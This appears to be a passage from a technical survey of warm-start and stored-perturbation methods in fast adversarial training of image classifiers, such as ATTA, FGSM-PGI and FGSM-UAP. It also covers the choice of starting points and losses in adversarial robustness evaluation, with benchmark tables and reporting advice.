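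Their training ran for only 30 epochs, while Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained for 110 epochs on CIFAR-10 in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*. The network collapsed at epoch 20 when perturbations started from zero, and random noise only delayed the collapse to epoch 74. Training with two steps of PGD did not collapse. Since the second step starts from the result of the first, the group concluded that a better starting point might be the solution.

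They also observed that the training attack's success rate fell sharply when the network collapsed. But that drop is part of what catastrophic overfitting means, so it doesn't show that weak attacks cause the collapse. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) has better evidence about the order of events. It reports that a few "abnormal" training examples, whose loss goes down after the attack instead of up, appear before the collapse, and that penalizing them prevents it.

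To track the collapse, Pan (2026) saved the weights of an FGSM-trained network every 100 batches in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, along with a running average that moves 0.05% of the way towards the current weights at each update. Between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.82 to 0.00, which left the single gradient step with no useful direction.

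The averaged weights stayed robust throughout, at 44% to 46%. Pan then measured robustness and training loss along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness along this line, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. The weights can therefore drift out of the robust region without any change in the loss that would push them back.

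Measurements every 50 batches showed that the two attack directions began to separate 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, so checking once per epoch is too infrequent to give reliable warning. A check that uses a weak attack may also miss the collapse itself. Accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86%, while ten steps defeated the network.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that perturbations computed on a collapsed network contain class-specific patterns that work on many images. The training attack uses the correct label to compute its gradient, so such a pattern could reveal the label to the network. That would explain how a network can classify attacked training images so well without being robust.

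### ATTA: one perturbation per image

Free training loses an image's perturbation as soon as the batch changes. Zheng and colleagues' method, ATTA, keeps it until the same image comes up in the next epoch. The attack then continues from the stored perturbation, takes as little as one step, and saves the result.

Reusing perturbations works only if they remain effective after the weight updates in between. Perturbations computed on the networks saved after each of the three previous epochs kept more than 93% of their effect on the current network, measured either by the errors they caused or by the loss. Perturbations from networks trained separately with other random seeds transferred less well.

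The steps therefore accumulate across epochs. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch for ten epochs raised the loss as much as 12 consecutive steps from a cold start. On MNIST, one step per epoch for 40 epochs matched 35 consecutive steps. A step computed on slightly older weights apparently raises the loss nearly as much as one computed on the current weights.

Weights change much faster early in training, and perturbations from that stage can be useless later. ATTA therefore discards all its stored perturbations every ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and starts again from small random noise, but it never resets them on MNIST.

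A bigger obstacle is data augmentation. Training on CIFAR-10 usually shifts each image by up to four pixels in each direction and mirrors half of them at random, so a perturbation from one epoch no longer lines up with the image in the next. ATTA solves this by storing the perturbation for a padded version of the original image. It applies the same shift and mirroring to the image and the stored perturbation, runs the attack, and reverses the transformation before saving the updated perturbation.

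Realigning the reused perturbations matters a great deal in ATTA. With one attack step per epoch, ATTA reached 51.0% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 42.6% when the perturbations were reused without realignment and 41.6% when training without augmentation. Realignment mattered far less in Tu and colleagues' attacks on vehicles, but in ATTA each perturbation has to match the details of one image.

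A stored perturbation is also a less useful starting point when the attack's objective changes between epochs. This happens when ATTA is combined with TRADES, a training method whose attack usually tries to move the network's prediction away from its prediction on the clean image, because the clean prediction changes as the network trains. When the attack used the fixed correct label as the reference instead, accuracy under attack rose from 52.1% to 54.5%.

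### How much faster ATTA is

Zheng and colleagues report that ATTA makes training up to 14 times as fast on CIFAR-10, with comparable robustness. These are their results for a Wide ResNet-34:

| Training | Steps per image and epoch | Accuracy under 20-step PGD (%) | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 | 22.3 | 435 |
| PGD | 10 | 47.1 | 2,027 |
| Free, m = 8 | – | 47.7 | 640 |
| YOPO-5-3 | – | 48.2 | 335 |
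| ATTA | 1 | 51.0 | 134 |
| ATTA | 10 | 54.3 | 690 |

Much of ATTA's speedup over PGD training doesn't come from the stored perturbations. Ten-step ATTA took about a third as long as ten-step PGD training, even though both use the same number of attack steps per image. This is probably because ATTA trained for only 40 epochs, while the PGD runs used the settings recommended in the original work. Replacing nine of ATTA's ten attack steps with a stored start cut the time by a further factor of 5.1 and lowered accuracy under attack by 3.4 points.

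The PGD baseline was also weak. In *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, ten-step PGD training with early stopping reached 55.1% accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack on the same architecture. This is slightly above ten-step ATTA and 4 points above one-step ATTA.

The source of the speedup is clearer on MNIST, because 40-step ATTA took longer than 40-step PGD training (4,650 seconds against 3,933). One-step ATTA matched the robustness of 40-step PGD training in 297 seconds. One-step PGD training reached only 15.8% robust accuracy, but it probably used the same small step of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, so its perturbations would have been mostly noise. Wong and colleagues also started from noise but took a larger step, and reached 88.8% against 89.9% for PGD training, without storing perturbations.

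ATTA also needs a lot of storage. For CIFAR-10, the padded perturbations contain 240 million numbers, or about 1 GB at four bytes each. Perturbations for a million ImageNet images at the usual resolution would take about 600 GB. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless used ATTA to train an ImageNet network in 97 hours on one GPU, and it was about as robust as a network trained with Free training (43.5% against 43.4%).

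### FGSM-PGI: starts from the training history

Jia and colleagues tried three stored starts for single-step training, under the name FGSM-PGI. They took the perturbation from the previous batch, from the same image in the previous epoch, or from a running combination of all earlier epochs. The combination uses momentum. If η is the stored start and g is the sign of the gradient at x + η, the method computes

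δ = Π[η + α·g]

G ← μG + g

η ← Π[η + α·sign(G)].

The network trains on δ, and the new η is the start for the next epoch. G is the momentum, and μ is 0.3.

With this setting, the momentum has no effect in the printed equations. The old part, μG, cannot exceed 0.3/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.43, while each nonzero entry of g is +1 or −1. The sum therefore always has the sign of g, and the new start is δ, as in the previous-epoch version. Momentum could change a sign only if μ were above 0.5. The two versions gave somewhat different results, so either the code computes G differently, for example from gradients without the sign function, or the difference is due to chance.

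The method also adds a regularization term to the training loss that penalises the squared distance between the network's outputs at x + η and x + δ. This encourages the network to respond smoothly between the starting perturbation and the finished one.

With momentum and the regularizer, a ResNet-18 reached 49.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, after 73 minutes of training. Ten-step PGD training reached 48.7% in 265 minutes. The two methods were also close on CIFAR-100, at 25.7% and 25.5%.

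On ImageNet, the group found it impractical to store perturbations for the whole dataset, so they used the previous-batch start. With a budget of 4, it reached 34.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 32.7% for a random start and 33.1% for Free training. With a budget of 8, accuracy collapsed to zero with the random start but reached 14.3% with the previous-batch start.

The group also proves that their starts make the attack converge faster than starting from noise does. The proof assumes that the Euclidean distance between the start and the finished perturbation is at most ε. Within that distance, at most one coordinate could move by the full ε, whereas an FGSM step moves thousands that far, so the proof has little bearing on the actual attack.

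### Separating the start from the regularizer

FGSM-PGI changes both the starting perturbation and the loss, and either could explain its success. Jia and colleagues tested every combination on CIFAR-10. The table shows percentage accuracy under AutoAttack, first at the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD and then at the end of training.

| Start | No regularizer, best | No regularizer, last | Regularizer, best | Regularizer, last |
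|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 37.1 | 0.0 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Previous batch | 43.3 | 42.1 | 47.5 | 47.2 |
| Previous epoch | 43.4 | 42.8 | 47.9 | 46.8 |
| Momentum | 44.0 | 43.3 | 49.0 | 49.0 |

All three stored starts prevented catastrophic overfitting without the regularizer, at least for 110 epochs at this budget. But a better start is not necessary, because the regularizer also prevented the overfitting with a random start, and that network was more robust than any network trained with a stored start alone.

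The regularizer also improved robustness more than the stored starts did. Adding it to the random start gained 9.7 points, while replacing the random start with the momentum version gained 6.9. With the regularizer already in use, the momentum start added only 2.2 points and the previous-batch start 0.7. However, the regularizer increased training time from 51 to 73 minutes, while the stored starts added no time.

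Even the 6.9-point gain is mostly due to the timing of the learning-rate cuts. The group lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of the weight updates, only at epochs 100 and 105. This usually raises robustness considerably, but the random-start network had already collapsed at epoch 74. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* reports that a random start with a shorter, cyclic schedule reached 42.9% in only 15 minutes, without collapsing. The best stored start without the regularizer was only 1.1 points better and took 51 minutes.

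Surprisingly, the previous-batch start prevented the collapse even though it belongs to different images, possibly because stored perturbations preserve some useful direction from before the gradients became unreliable. Suppose every coordinate of the start has the right sign and magnitude ε, and the next step, also of size ε, has random signs. Half the coordinates stay the same and the other half move to zero, so the perturbation keeps half its gain in the linear model. From random noise, the same step would leave no gain on average. A stored perturbation for the same image could therefore keep training useful for an epoch or so after the gradient step had failed. A perturbation from the previous batch would work less well, because only the part common to different images could help. Nobody seems to have measured this, but recording the loss at the stored start during a collapse would be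 a simple test.

### FGSM-SDI: a learned start

FGSM-SDI, the method in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, produces its starts with the generator mentioned earlier instead of storing perturbations. The generator takes the image and its gradient signs as inputs. It is small, with three layers and roughly 80,000 weights. It trains alongside the classifier, but to raise the loss after one FGSM step from its start rather than lower it.

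FGSM-SDI has no additional regularizer, so its results are a cleaner test of the start. It needs a gradient for the generator's input and another for the attack, which makes two-step PGD training the natural comparison. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, last (%) | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2 steps | 44.5 | 44.1 | 77 |
| PGD, 4 steps | 45.1 | 44.6 | 119 |
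| PGD, 10 steps | 48.7 | 48.9 | 265 |
| FGSM-SDI | 48.5 | 47.9 | 83 |

FGSM-SDI, which learns its starting perturbation, scored about 4 points higher than simply taking two steps and took 8% more time. It also scored 4.5 points higher than the best stored start without a regularizer, but took 32 minutes longer. FGSM-PGI with its regularizer scored slightly higher than FGSM-SDI and took less time.

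The generator's inputs mattered more than its training. With only the gradient signs as input, it reached 44.3%, about the same as two-step PGD training. With only the image, it reached 36.7% at best and then collapsed to zero. The image-only generator was trained to produce strong starts throughout, so optimising the start is not enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting. The starts that did prevent it all contained gradient information, either from earlier in training or from a second pass.

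Training the generator more often didn't help either. Robustness was highest with one generator update for every 20 classifier updates and lower when the two were updated equally often, so training against a stronger generator does not necessarily make the classifier more robust.

### FGSM-UAP: one perturbation for many images

Pan, Li and Yao (2024) point out in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* that augmentation changes the image in every epoch, so the perturbation stored by FGSM-PGI accumulates gradients from many shifted and mirrored versions. It should therefore work on all of them, like a universal perturbation for a single image. In their measurements, the stored perturbation fooled a network about as often on augmented images as on the originals, whereas ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations lost much of their effect when the image moved.

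ATTA avoids this averaging by realigning every perturbation. Pan and colleagues instead shared perturbations between images, in three variants of FGSM-UAP. The first keeps a single perturbation for the whole dataset, and the second keeps one for each class. In the third, a small network selects from a fixed set according to the image's features, and this selection takes an extra forward pass. After each batch, the method uses the new gradient signs to update the perturbations it applied.

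All three variants use FGSM-PGI's regularizer. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint:

| Stored perturbations | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One per training image (FGSM-PGI) | 49.0 | 26.5 |
| One in total | 48.7 | 26.5 |
| One per class | 48.8 | 26.5 |
| 50 or 200, chosen by features | 49.2 | 26.6 |

A single perturbation shared by all 50,000 images worked almost as well as a separate one for each image. This suggests that the benefit comes mainly from the regularizer and from having a nonzero start, because one perturbation can't put the attack close to its solution for every image on a robust network. Pan and colleagues did not test random noise with the same regularizer and weight averaging, so their results don't show how much even the single perturbation contributes.

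On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the runs with shared perturbations scored 18.1% to 18.6%, against 17.6% for FGSM-PGI. However, those runs also averaged the network's weights, while the FGSM-PGI figures are identical to those Jia and colleagues had published earlier. The averaging could easily account for a difference of one point.

### Where these methods stand in 2026

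Differences in schedules, weight averaging and baselines affect most of these comparisons. Pan and Yao (2026) removed many of them in *FastAT Benchmark*, which trains more than twenty methods with the same network, number of epochs and learning-rate schedule. These are some of their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Start | AutoAttack (%) | Time (min) | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
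| FGSM-RS | Random noise | 43.1 | 32 | 1.39 |
| N-FGSM | Larger random noise | 47.8 | 32 | 1.39 |
| Free | Previous replay or batch | 44.3 | 33 | 1.40 |
| FGSM-PGI | Stored for each image | 49.9 | 44 | 2.54 |
| FGSM-UAP | One shared perturbation | 49.4 | 43 | 1.40 |
| FGSM-UAP | Chosen by features | 49.7 | 49 | 1.40 |
| NuAT | Random noise | 50.1 | 49 | 1.90 |
| PGD with weight averaging | Cold start | 50.5 | 117 | 1.39 |

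FGSM-PGI comes within 0.6 points of PGD training and takes 38% of the time. It uses 1.15 GB more memory than random-start training, about enough to store a perturbation and its momentum for every training image. FGSM-UAP, which uses shared perturbations, avoids almost all of this extra memory and scores at most half a point lower.

However, some methods that start from random noise now perform about as well as those that start from stored perturbations. N-FGSM draws its noise from a range wider than the perturbation budget and adjusts the step size to match. It comes within about 2 points of FGSM-PGI in three quarters of the time, without storing perturbations. NuAT also starts from noise and relies on a regularizer that makes the outputs for clean and attacked images more alike. It is slightly more robust than all the stored-start methods in the table.

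Weight averaging has a larger effect than any of these starts. In the benchmark, PGD training reached 44.3% without it, 6.2 points less than with it. Some of the robustness once credited to better attacks during training may therefore have come from choices unrelated to the attack.

Plain random-start training remains unreliable, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points over three runs, compared with 0.1 for FGSM-PGI. Training from stored perturbations is clearly more stable, but this benchmark tests it only with FGSM-PGI's regularizer, which also prevented the collapse when Jia and colleagues combined it with random noise. Pan and Yao did not include that combination, ATTA, or FGSM-SDI. Adding the noise and regularizer combination would be most useful, because comparing it with FGSM-PGI would show what the stored perturbations add under equal conditions.

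Other recent work does not change the attack's starting point. One remedy reviewed in *SORA* (2026) sets the step size for each image according to how similar its noise is to its gradient. Pan stores weights instead of perturbations. Each attack begins from fresh noise, and two regularizers keep the outputs for clean and attacked images close together. Once per epoch, the method checks accuracy under ten-step PGD on a separate set of images. If accuracy has dropped too far below its previous best, the method resets the weights to their running average.

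Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without these resets, and none did with them. The networks trained with resets reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, practically the same as PGD training with weight averaging and higher than every fast method in the benchmark. On CIFAR-100, Pan's method reached 27.15%, a quarter of a point above PGD training, in roughly half the time. However, the reset failed with plain FGSM from a zero start, where the drift is strong enough to move the average too.

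Free training is no longer competitive in the benchmark, but researchers still use it when they need robust networks without much compute. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), a study of how well adversarial examples from robust networks transfer to other models, trained its networks this way.

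## Starting points in robustness evaluation

An attack on a trained model can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. Accuracy under attack counts an image as safe whenever the attack finds no adversarial example, so it is only an upper bound on robustness. Evaluators want the lowest accuracy that any permitted attack can reach, and they care less about speed. A warm start that halves the number of steps but misses adversarial examples that a random start would have found makes the model look more robust than it is.

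Ordinary starting points can also make a network look more robust than it is. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) examined two defences that made the loss harder to maximise by gradient ascent without making the network robust. PGD with default settings overstated their robustness, but PGD with many random restarts and tuned settings found adversarial examples that the default attack had missed.

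### One start or many

An evaluator who runs several attacks keeps the model's worst result for each image, so adding a warm start to a set of random ones can never raise the measured accuracy. The only risk is wasted computation. Replacing the random starts with a warm one is riskier, because repeating PGD from one fixed start finds nothing new and the path may end in a cycle. A universal perturbation would also send many attacks towards its few dominant labels, even when the boundary to another label is closer.

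Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, describe this kind of failure for ordinary PGD. The first gradient may lead towards one wrong label when the only adversarial examples within the budget belong to another. Random noise varies the first direction, but they point out that this helps only over several restarts. Their attack starts with every coordinate at −ε or +ε, chosen at random, because they argue that gradients are more reliable further from the clean image. In the linear model this is a poor start, since the perturbation has full size but a sign agreement of only one half. However, their evaluation attack takes 100 steps, which is enough to recover.

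Attacks can also explore without restarts. *WITCHcraft* uses random step sizes to get some of the variety of restarts within one run. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) instead changes the update direction, using gradients from earlier steps. Five runs of that attack from random starts, each of 100 steps, had almost the same success rate as a single run of 500 steps, so its variety came from its updates rather than its starts.

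### Starts that point to different labels

Random noise changes the pixels but barely changes the network's output. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, measured this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by comparing its scores for the same image at different random starts. The average distance between two sets of scores was 0.38, and two PGD steps from noise raised it only to 0.43.

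Their method, output-diversified initialization, chooses a random direction in the space of scores. It draws a weight between −1 and 1 for each label and collects these weights in a vector w. From a noisy image, it then takes two steps that raise the weighted sum of the scores f:

δ ← Π[δ + ε·sign(∇(w·f(x + δ)))]

If w has a large positive weight for "truck" and a negative one for "dog", the starting point makes the image look more like a truck and less like a dog to the network. PGD then runs from that point, and each restart uses a new w. The average distance between the scores rose to 6.41.

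With 20 restarts and the same total number of steps, these starting points lowered accuracy under attack from 46.06% to 44.45% on a robust CIFAR-10 model and from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet model. On MNIST, the change was only 0.1 points. With a tuned step size, the attack reached 44.00% on the CIFAR-10 model using 3,000 steps per image. The best earlier attack, which targeted each wrong label in turn, took 180,000 steps to reach 44.03%.

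A single diversified start is sometimes worse than noise, because half of the random directions raise the correct label's score, which the attack then has to undo. The benefit comes from having many different starts, of which only one has to work. A good start for an evaluator may therefore be quite different from a good start for someone who has time for only two steps and needs high sign agreement on the first try.

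Better starts can also change which defence looks best. Tashiro and colleagues tested six published defences on CIFAR-10. Twenty random starts lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 3.2 points compared with one, and 20 diversified starts lowered it by a further 0.8 to 17 points. The largest further drop took the third-ranked defence from 56.5% to 39.5%, which put it last, and the top two changed places. But in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, random restarts did not change the comparison between two types of network.

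### Learning directions from images already attacked

Diversified starts need no earlier computation. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) turned them into a kind of warm start by carrying information from one image to the next. They attacked 11 defended models from random directions w and recorded which directions led to success. The successful directions were unevenly spread, with a different bias for each model. On some models, they lowered the correct label's score and raised the eventual wrong label's score, as expected. On others, they raised the correct label's score, which the group attributes to gradient masking.

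Adaptive Auto Attack uses this bias in three stages:

1. In the first round, it attacks every image from a random direction.
2. It adds up the directions that led to adversarial examples and stores the sign of the sum for each label.
3. In later rounds, it draws the correct label's weight mostly from the side with the stored sign. It gives one other label, chosen at random, a weight of 0.8 with its stored sign and leaves the remaining weights random.

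On CIFAR-10, the attack stores ten signs instead of a perturbation with 3,072 coordinates. For each new image, gradient steps turn these signs into a perturbation that fits that image. This avoids the main weakness of universal perturbations on robust networks, where perturbations for different images have little of their pixel pattern in common but may still share a useful direction in the output.

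To isolate the effect of the learned directions, the group compared them with random and reversed ones, using five rounds of 30 steps. These are the accuracies under attack for five of the 11 defences in that test, in per cent:

| Defence | Reversed | Random | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RST | 59.81 | 59.80 | 59.63 |
| Pre-training | 55.48 | 55.11 | 54.96 |
| Sensible | 41.14 | 37.95 | 37.19 |
| Interpolation | 55.47 | 42.52 | 40.01 |
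| Regularization | 24.82 | 9.99 | 7.75 |

Learning the directions lowered measured accuracy by only 0.10 to 0.18 points on seven of the 11 models and by 0.4 to 2.5 points on the other four. On those four, reversing the directions raised measured accuracy by 2 to 15 points. Relying on a badly chosen start could therefore weaken an evaluation far more than a well-chosen start would strengthen it. The Interpolation model appears to be 55% accurate when attacked with reversed directions, but only 36% accurate under AutoAttack.

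The complete attack did better than AutoAttack on all 47 models in the main comparison. It lowered accuracy by a further 0.1 points on average, using about a tenth as many forward passes and a fifth as many backward passes. Part of this saving comes from dropping images rather than from the choice of starting points. Before each round, the attack drops the images with the lowest loss, eventually up to 97% of them, and uses its steps on the rest.

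### Starting where the gradient changes fastest

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, looked for a start that would help a single short run. They noticed that after a successful random start, the loss and the gradient grew faster with each step. This suggested starting in a direction where the gradient changes quickly. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, contains that information but is far too large to compute. Its product with a random direction d takes only two gradients:

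Hd ≈ [∇L(x + rd) − ∇L(x)] / r, for a small distance r.

PGD starts from a point in a direction biased towards the one in which the gradient changes fastest. On one CIFAR-10 network, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5, five steps of ordinary PGD left accuracy at 7.11%. Using two of the five backward passes to find the start and three for PGD steps lowered accuracy to 4.82%. A second version, which approximates the inverse of the Hessian, lowered it to 3.60% with the same number of passes.

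The second-order start only made the attack faster. The network was not robust at all, since 100 steps of ordinary PGD brought its accuracy below 0.1%. It had been trained with an excessive penalty on large weights, which made it slow to attack. After five steps, it looked 7 points more robust than a network trained without the penalty, which had 0.12% accuracy. A second-order start can partly correct such an overestimate when an evaluator can't run more steps, but more steps correct it completely.

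Changing the loss can matter more than changing the starting point, especially when a network is so confident that cross-entropy gives almost no gradient. On another of the pair's networks, PGD reduced accuracy to 6.26%. They then attacked the images the network still classified correctly, this time targeting the second most likely label, and accuracy fell to 0.10%.

### Beginning with a different loss

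An attack can also use one loss to find a starting point and another to continue from it. In *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) switched the loss partway through a 100-step run. They describe this as a more complicated form of initialization, since the second loss starts from the perturbation built with the first. On 15 robust CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy followed by the margin loss (the highest wrong score minus the correct one) lowered accuracy by an average of 1.05 points more than the better of the two alone. Combining two very similar losses gained nothing. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (2020) had already automated a broader version of the idea, using an evolutionary search to find sequences of attacks in which each starts from the previous one's output. This offline search produces a sequence of attacks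 to run rather than a precomputed perturbation.

In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, applied the idea to Auto-PGD. AutoAttack contains a fast untargeted version of Auto-PGD and a slower targeted version, which repeats the attack for several wrong labels. The pair wanted the strength of the second at the price of the first. They combined cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

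DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the correct label's score, max z_i is the highest score among the other labels, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. Because of the division, multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change the loss.

Auto-PGD evaluates the loss and its gradient once at the starting point before its main loop. Variant A uses cross-entropy for that first evaluation and DLR afterwards. Auto-PGD's first step is 2ε long, enough to move any coordinate from one edge of the budget to the other, so the cross-entropy gradient determines the corner of the budget from which DLR continues.

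Before the DLR phase, variant A+ adds a few steps that push the image away from its tenth most likely label, which on CIFAR-10 is the least likely of the ten classes. As printed, the objective for these steps even rewards a higher score for the correct label. The variant switches to ordinary DLR once the tenth most likely label stops changing for most images.

These are the results for a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 steps:

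| Attack | Accuracy under attack (%) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy throughout | 70.28 | 272 |
| DLR throughout | 68.23 | 276 |
| Cross-entropy, then DLR (Variant A) | 67.67 | 276 |
| Variant A+ | 67.44 | 275 |
| DLR, then cross-entropy (Variant B) | 69.55 | 274 |
| Targeted | 67.29 | 1,938 |

Variant A+ came within 0.15 points of the targeted attack in a seventh of the time. Variant A was stronger than DLR alone on all 12 models in the study, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Variant A+ was slightly stronger than Variant A and came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on 11 of the models. On the other, which was trained on photographs of house numbers, the gap was 0.7 points.

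Variant B, which starts with DLR and then uses cross-entropy as the main loss, was worse than DLR alone but better than cross-entropy alone on all eight models where Al-Najjar and Jelasity tried it. They conclude from its weakness that cross-entropy is the better starting loss, but their results suggest that starting with either loss helps when the other is the main loss. Variant B is worse than the opposite order mainly because cross-entropy is the weaker main loss. Starting with a different loss helps perhaps because it sends some images towards a label that the main loss would not have chosen.

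There may also be a more mundane explanation. Auto-PGD stores the point with the highest loss so far and, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes, returns to it whenever it halves the step size. Cross-entropy is always positive, while DLR is never positive for a correctly classified image. If the code keeps the first cross-entropy value as the highest loss, no DLR value can exceed it until the attack succeeds, so Variant A would keep returning to its starting point, making it closer to an attack with built-in restarts. Recomputing the first loss value with DLR would show whether this matters.

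The hybrid attack computes its start online from the image, so it is not a warm start and needs no offline computation. Its results still show that the first move can change the result of a 100-step attack on a robust model, and they suggest testing stored perturbations made with a different loss from the one used for refinement. But the hybrid attack's advantage disappears when the evaluator also runs the targeted attack. Each of the five untargeted attacks, combined with the targeted one, gave between 67.25% and 67.31%.

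### How much of a lead survives

Yang and colleagues found almost no difference between random and zero starts for seven-step PGD on a robust ResNet-18. With two other update rules, the zero start was better by only 0.03 and 0.16 points. Neither start uses any information about the model, so these results don't rule out gains from starts that do.

The same group also directly tested an informed starting point. They replaced the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps with steps of their own method, which drops the sign function, and compared the modified attack with the original on 11 robust models. After two steps, the modified attack had lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 3.0 percentage points more than the original. After 100 steps, the difference was between 0 and 0.33 points. On one CIFAR-10 model, the difference shrank from 3.03 points to 0.05.

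Evaluators should probably expect this from a good stored perturbation on a robust classifier. Much larger gains can last when gradients are noisy and the attack has to transfer. For example, SPARK's generated starts still led by 3.4 points after 600 steps. The diversified starts of Tashiro and colleagues also gained more, but by adding variety across 20 restarts.

The first step of a modern attack may overwrite a stored perturbation. A first step of 2ε moves every coordinate with a nonzero gradient to the edge of the budget, wherever it started. The perturbation then affects only the first gradient, unless Auto-PGD later returns to it as the best point so far. The attack in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024), which starts from uniform noise, also begins with a step of 2ε and returns to that size for its second stage. A smaller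 first step is worth trying when adding a warm start to such an attack.

### What to report

An evaluator who uses a warm start should report which model, images and loss produced it, and how much computation that took. These details matter most when comparing defences. If the start comes from an attack on one of the compared models, that model may look weaker than the others only because the start suits it best.

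An evaluation that uses a warm start needs a cold-start result with the same number of forward and backward passes, including those spent computing the starting perturbation. Cinà and colleagues limit the number of passes for every attack they compare. Each attack needs its own tuned step size and results for several run lengths, up to the point where more steps no longer lower the model's accuracy.

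The headline figure should be the worst case for each image across both warm and random starts. The number of images broken only by the warm start and the number broken only by random starts are also useful to report. If only random starts broke many of the images, using the warm start alone would have overstated robustness. Durgule makes a similar distinction, using one random start to study the path of an attack but the worst of three to measure robustness.

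Evaluating models with randomized predictions takes extra care, because repeated attacks can succeed by luck. If such a model gets an unperturbed image wrong 2% of the time, 100 tries have an 87% chance of producing at least one error. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids this by using a fixed set of noise vectors for each attack.

Evaluators should also disclose any shortcuts and estimate their effect. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40 steps instead of 100, tested a quarter of the images and left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Its accuracies were about 0.5 percentage points higher than those on the public leaderboard. This difference is several times the gain from Liu and colleagues' learned directions on most models. On a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test set, a gain of 0.1 points amounts to two or three images.
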